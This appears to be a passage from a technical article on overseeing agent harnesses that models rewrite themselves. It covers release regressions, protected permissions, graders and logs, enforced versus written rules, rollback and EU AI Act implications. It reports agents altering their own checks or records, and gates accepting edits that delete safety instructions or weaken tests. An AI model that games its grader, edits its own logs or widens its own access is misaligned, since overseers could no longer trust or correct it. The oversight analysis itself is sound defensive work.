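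Large reversals are unusual. On 447 tasks, Liu and Han found that eight of twelve differences between two harnesses with the same model were no more than 5 points. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), the gap between the best and worst model was 5.2 times as large as the gap between the best and worst harness. But a developer's combination of model and harness may still be one of the exceptions.

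Some self-written improvements survive a change of model. Wu and colleagues moved their merged harness from DeepSeek-V4-Flash to two other models without changing it. GLM-5.2 gained six successful runs out of 267 and MiniMax-2.5 gained nine. Both gains are small enough to be chance, but the harness did no visible harm. Nobody can tell from the code whether a harness will work with another model, so the practical remedy is to rerun the tests whenever the model changes.

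### Regressions in harnesses that people maintain

Unexpected behaviour is also common in harnesses that people maintain. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested 35 releases of one such harness, Qwen Code, running each release twice on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

The success rate ranged from 23% to 39% across releases, and one of the earliest scored highest. Chance explains part of this range. The two runs of a task agreed 87.7% of the time, which implies that rerunning one unchanged release 35 times would produce a spread of about 10 points. The observed spread of 16 points suggests that some releases were really better than others, but the best and worst scores probably exaggerate the difference.

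Token use increased much more clearly, from an average of about 391,000 tokens per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest. One release came out a day after its predecessor and solved the same 26% of tasks with 52% more tokens. It included rewritten search tools and a change to how the model receives tool output. Both changes passed all the project's automated tests, which checked whether the software ran correctly but not how an agent behaved in it.

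Across 35 releases of one product, changes to context management and to the code that communicates with the model were most often associated with worse results, while changes to security features and extensions were usually harmless. This is only an association, but it gives developers a reason to test the first two kinds of change more thoroughly. Automated searches also edit context management, which ModularRSI treats as one of its five modules.

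A search with an acceptance gate has the advantage over this release process of running the agent on real tasks before it keeps a change. But the gate can only catch regressions in what it measures. The Self-Harness gate counts only passes, so it could accept a change like the one in a later Qwen Code release, which raised the success rate from 26% to 33% but more than doubled token use.

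## Overseeing software that the system rewrites

A search can change an agent's behavior overnight without a new model. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay on Philipp Schmid's website, describes an agent that spent 17 hours and about $50 of computing time revising a harness for Kimi K3. Better retries, loop detection and process handling raised the number of Terminal-Bench tasks the model solved from 69 to 79 out of 89. Test results from the day before would have understated what the revised agent could do. But all the changes were in code, so a person could read them, compare them with the old version and undo them.

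### Readable code and rapid change

A harness edit is easier to review than further training because it appears as a list of added and deleted lines. A reviewer can see that a retry limit rose from three to five, test that change separately and restore the old value. Further training can change billions of a model's weights, and nobody can tell from reading them what the model will now do differently.

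In their paper on STOP, a program that improves its own code, Zelikman and colleagues argue that advances in the code around a model are easier to interpret than advances in the model itself. They cite Paul Christiano, whose 2023 post *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* argues that improvements in language-model agents seem good for safety. They would also rather encounter problems first with GPT-4 in a simple experiment than with a stronger model in real use.

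A commenter on Christiano's post doubts that agents will stay so readable. They expect developers to use reinforcement learning to train more of the step-by-step work into the model, instead of leaving it in separate steps that people can follow. HASE and SIA already move partly in this direction by changing a model's weights as well as its harness.

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues archive every code change with its evaluation, so they can trace how an agent developed and return to an earlier version. But they warn that repeated self-modification could make an agent's logic too complex for people to understand or control. If the benchmark doesn't measure safety, selection could also amplify unsafe behaviour over many generations. They found no harmful behaviour in their own agents, which worked on programming benchmarks in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits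 what a program can reach.

People have to review only the edits a loop keeps, not every edit it tries. RRSI's legal search kept four small edits, which someone could read in an afternoon. A complete new program from Meta-Harness would take longer. Prime Agent's `/refine` command can change stored instructions and skills in the middle of a job, so people have no time to review the changes unless the agent pauses.

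A reviewer also can't tell from reading an edit how the model will respond to it. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, cites research in which removing one sentence about a task's permitted scope raised an agent's rate of out-of-scope actions from 0 to 17.1%. The argument from readability is therefore stronger for program logic, such as a limit on steps, than for instructions, which make up much of what these searches write.

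### What the proposer must not control

Shah and Kathrotia propose that in all self-improving harnesses, the editable code must never control its own permissions, grading or audit logs. This rule divides what many people call the harness into editable code and protected controls. Zhang and colleagues, for example, include permission policies in their definition of a harness, although the Self-Harness proposer can edit only the parts on its list.

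Permissions limit the harm that a bad edit can do. Under Shah and Kathrotia's rule, a revised harness can't give itself more access to files, the network or other processes than the version it came from:

```
permissions(new harness) ⊆ permissions(old harness)
```

If the first version can write only in the project folder, no later version can write anywhere else until a person grants more access, no matter how many edits the loop accepts.

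Shah and Kathrotia would keep tests, grading scripts and logs in storage that the agent can't write to. They report that agents have sometimes altered their own checks or records. Grading has to stay out of the agent's reach because a search keeps whatever scores higher, including an edit that raises the score only by making the tests easier. The logs need protection too, since reviewers use them to reconstruct what an agent did and the next proposer uses them to diagnose failures.

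*HERA* (2026), which evolves harnesses for agents that need to know when to abstain, sets more detailed limits on what its optimiser may change. The optimiser may change prompts, memory management, skills, control logic, subagents and the harness's own tools. It may not change the tools that act on the environment, the task descriptions, the scoring rules, the data splits or the budgets. A harness tool can process information the agent already has, but every action on the environment goes through a shared runtime. In a customer-service agent, for example, the optimiser could write a function that sorts past orders, but it couldn't change what the refund command does.

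It is harder to decide where to keep saved memories, learned rules and generated plugins, because the agent needs to write them but a bad one can affect many later tasks. Shah and Kathrotia treat them as untrusted input, record where each came from and limit the tokens that each skill and session can use. Read-only storage prevents direct changes to the grader, whereas a record of a memory's origin mostly helps people find a problem after it has occurred. Until then, the permission limits have to contain the damage.

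The separation is also difficult in a harness with few fixed parts. In DeepSeek Harness, even the sandbox is a plugin, and Schmid warns that this gives an agent more ways to weaken a permission boundary. The limits then have to come from outside the harness, for example from the operating system. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents ran in sandboxes with strict time limits, little network access and no means of changing the host computer. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also suggest an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest of the system, but they leave this for later work.

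A fixed grader limits how far a self-improving loop can go. *Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that a fully recursive system would have to make its own tests harder without learning to manipulate them, and that no public system does this yet. For now, people have to write the harder tests.

### Written rules and enforced limits

Many developers write security rules as instructions in `CLAUDE.md` files. Claude Code also has built-in controls, such as a `deny` rule that blocks a command before it runs. Yan measured how many of the written rules these controls could enforce. A program searched 481 public files for words such as "never" and "must" and found 4,661 candidate passages. A language model then classified 870 of them as security rules. Two security practitioners independently labelled a sample of 180 passages to check the model's classifications.

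Under the strictest standard, a control had to cover the whole rule, including its conditions, without extra code. Only an estimated 4.4% of the rules had such a control (95% interval 2.6 to 6.7%). Looser standards gave estimates of 14.3% and 16.6%. These examples show where the line falls:

| Written rule | Matching control? | Reason |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Never run `npm publish` | Yes | A `deny` rule can block the command |
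| Commit and push only when asked | Yes | Claude Code can ask for approval first |
| Run `npm publish` only when cutting a release | No | The control can't tell whether this is a release |
| Never commit secrets | No | The controls don't inspect the content of a commit |

Even without a matching control, the model may follow a rule, or the developers may enforce it with their own scripts, which Yan did not count. The word search also missed about a third of the security rules in a set of files that a person read in full, and most of the rules came from recent, little-known projects.

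Still, someone who writes "never" in a rule can't tell from the wording whether the software can enforce it or whether it is only advice to the model. Yan suggests that agent software show beside each rule whether a control enforces it, and log the occasions when the rule would have applied.

The difference between a prompt instruction and an enforced permission rule matters more when a model can edit the harness. A model that proposes a shorter prompt might delete "ask before deleting production data". A gate that counts only solved tasks could accept that edit, because the agent no longer stops to wait for an answer. Context compaction can also drop the instruction from the model's input without anyone editing the file. A permission rule outside the editable code would survive both.

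A proposer could strengthen a written rule by turning it into a hook that blocks the command the rule forbids. Someone would then have to move the hook outside the editable code, or a later edit could remove it.

### One edit from proposal to rollback

In this invented example, the agent that repairs date handling often can't run its tests because a package is missing. The proposer writes a hook that installs missing packages and reruns the tests, and attaches this record:

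```
problem      tests cannot start, package missing (9 of 31 failures)
change       hook "before stopping" in verify.py
expected     more runs end with a completed test
could break  slower runs; wrong version may change test results
new access   network, to download packages
```

The first four lines contain what a Self-Harness proposer has to record for every edit. The fifth is an addition that tells the approval system whether a person needs to decide. The edit then goes through these steps:

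1. A program saves the record together with the exact code changes, the version they start from and the name of the model that wrote them.
2. Another program compares the record with the code. It rejects the edit if the code changes a file that the record doesn't mention or one outside the editable folder. It also checks for new access that the record leaves out.
3. Software tests check the hook, including one that removes a package on purpose. The agent then attempts held-in and held-out tasks in a sandbox with its own copy of the packages, and a grader outside the proposer's control counts passes and tokens.
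4. The edit passes, but it asks for network access, so a person has to decide. The reviewer sees that the tests need only six packages and adds them to the agent's environment. The proposer removes the download code and keeps the code that reruns the tests. This revised edit goes through steps 1 to 3 again.
5. The operator uses the new harness for a small share of jobs and compares it with the old one.
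6. If failures or costs rise, the operator switches all jobs back to the old version.

Switching back works only if the stored version is complete. HERA keeps instructions, configuration files and code together in one versioned bundle, so an old prompt can't end up running with new code. Restoring the bundle doesn't undo what the agent did while running the faulty version. Changed files and sent messages remain, and a memory saved then can influence the next run. The operator has to find these effects in the logs and deal with them separately.

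An old version's good score can also date from before the operator tightened the safety rules, so Shah and Kathrotia recommend retesting archived harnesses whenever those rules change.

The acceptance rules in Self-Harness and the Darwin Gödel Machine don't include human approval of each edit. That suits a sandboxed benchmark, where mistakes do little harm. In a product, reviewing every edit by hand would remove much of the benefit of automation, but without any human approval the loop could make decisions that its tests don't cover. The table applies Shah and Kathrotia's boundaries to typical edits.

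| Edit | Who decides |
| :- | :- |
| Shorten old tool output, count repeated errors or repair a parser | The gate, if all tests pass |
| Raise a step or token limit | The gate, up to a maximum that people set |
| Change a safety instruction or remove a check before stopping | A person |
| Use a new outside tool, folder or network address | A person |
| Save a rule or plugin for other users | A person, who can see where it came from |
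| Change permissions, grading or logs | People only, in a separate process |

The first row still carries some risk, because code that shortens the history can remove a safety instruction along with old output. The automatic tests should therefore include long tasks in which the agent has to obey an instruction given at the beginning. People can also review a random sample of the edits the gate accepts.

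### Guides to a changing harness

A reviewer needs to know what else an edit affects. The hook in the example is short, but the code that trims test output or ends a run may be in other files. *Harness Handbook* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a guide that organises a harness by what it does instead of by file.

The guide's first level describes the whole system, the second describes each stage of a run, and the third links each stage to the code that carries it out. A separate index lists data that several stages share. A reviewer of the test hook could start at the stage that ends a run, then use the index to find other code that changes the test output.

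A program first extracts the functions and the calls between them without using a language model. A language model then sorts the code into stages and writes the descriptions. After every code change, the program updates the affected entries, or rebuilds the guide if the stages themselves have changed. If it can't interpret some of the code, it freezes the entry or records a gap instead of guessing. It also checks whether the changes match the ones announced in the plan, much like step 2 of the example.

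Wang and colleagues tested the guide with 30 change requests for Codex and 30 for Terminus-2. DeepSeek-V4-Pro planned each change with and without the guide, and three models judged the plans. On Codex, the plans made with the guide won 38.3% of the comparisons and lost 28.3%. On Terminus-2, they won 45.6% and lost 26.7%. The rest were ties. Planning with the guide also used 12.7% fewer tokens on Codex and 8.6% fewer on Terminus-2.

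The guide seems to have helped most with finding the right code. Wang and colleagues found that the proportion of Codex plans that had no files in common with Claude Opus 4.8's plans fell from 37.0% to 14.8%. When they used GPT-5.5's plans as the reference instead, the proportion stayed at 21.4%.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro was both the planner and one of the three judges, and the experiment scored plans, not finished changes. Wang and colleagues suggest using the guide to audit behaviour and to predict what a change might break, but they tested neither use. The program checks that every link leads to existing code, but this doesn't prove that the model described the code correctly. A reviewer still has to open the code before approving an important edit.

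The same kind of information can help a search. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) presents AHE as an "observability stack", a set of tools for seeing what a system does, and reports that a coding agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 69.7 to 77.0. Wang and colleagues likewise plan to give their guide to agents that improve their own harnesses. Such tools could speed up both the edits and the review, so they may not help reviewers keep up.

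### What a safety test covers

A safety test result applies only to the model and harness tested. If an agent breaks no rules in 300 independent test cases that resemble its real work, an evaluator can be 95% confident that it breaks rules in fewer than about 1% of such cases (3 divided by 300). That estimate doesn't cover the agent after its harness is edited. In the banking experiment, Qwen3.8-flash-next followed the conduct rules less often in one harness than in another.

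The result of a capability test depends on the harness as well as the model. When both ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the Darwin Gödel Machine's evolved agent solved about three times as many SWE-bench tasks as its starting agent. Zelikman and colleagues concluded from their work on STOP that people may misjudge future models that aren't tested with strong harnesses.

In guidelines published in 2024, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, asks evaluators to distinguish a model's real limits from failures that better tools or prompts could fix, and to allow a safety margin for later improvements. The margin can cover a few expected improvements, but the gains from a harness that keeps changing may eventually exceed it. The UK AI Security Institute's open-source testing framework, Inspect, keeps the agent separate from the tasks and the scoring, so an evaluator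 can rerun the same test with a different harness.

Repeating a full safety evaluation after every edit would be expensive, so a developer needs a rule for when to retest. The developer should compare each new version with the last one that was fully evaluated, because comparing it only with the version just before it would miss gradual change. For example, if the rule calls for a retest after a gain of 5 points, ten edits that add 2 points each would never trigger one when each version is compared only with the previous one, even though the score rises by 20 points in total.

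Some changes, such as a new model, wider permissions or a different safety instruction, justify a retest regardless of the score. An evaluator also has to record the exact versions of the model and harness, the available tools, and the limits on steps and tokens, because without those details nobody can tell whether a result still applies.

### Harness changes under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models inside them. A harness is part of the system, so changes to it matter mainly under the rules for AI systems.

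Under Article 3(23) of the Act, a later change to a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, is a "substantial modification" if it meets two conditions. First, the provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Second, the change affects the system's compliance with those requirements or alters its intended purpose.

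This definition doesn't depend on the model's weights, so a harness edit can qualify. Shortening old tool output probably wouldn't qualify. An edit that lets the agent reject applicants without involving a person might, because human oversight is one of the requirements. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, and a company that substantially modifies another provider's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

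Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn after release does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. A provider might use this exception for narrow edits, such as changing a step limit within a range of 12 to 30. It is less clear whether a frozen model in a changing harness "continues to learn" in the Act's sense. A provider would also struggle to describe in advance code that a model has not yet written.

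Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A harness edit involves no training, so it doesn't meet this test however much it improves the agent. A system that also trains the model's weights, such as SIA, could in principle meet the test, but such training usually needs far less than a third of the original computing power.

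The original developer's duties don't depend on that test. If its model is classified under the Act as having systemic risk, Article 55 requires the developer to assess and reduce such risks, including those that stem from the model's use. The developer may therefore have to consider what the model could do in harnesses that other people, or the model itself, will write later.
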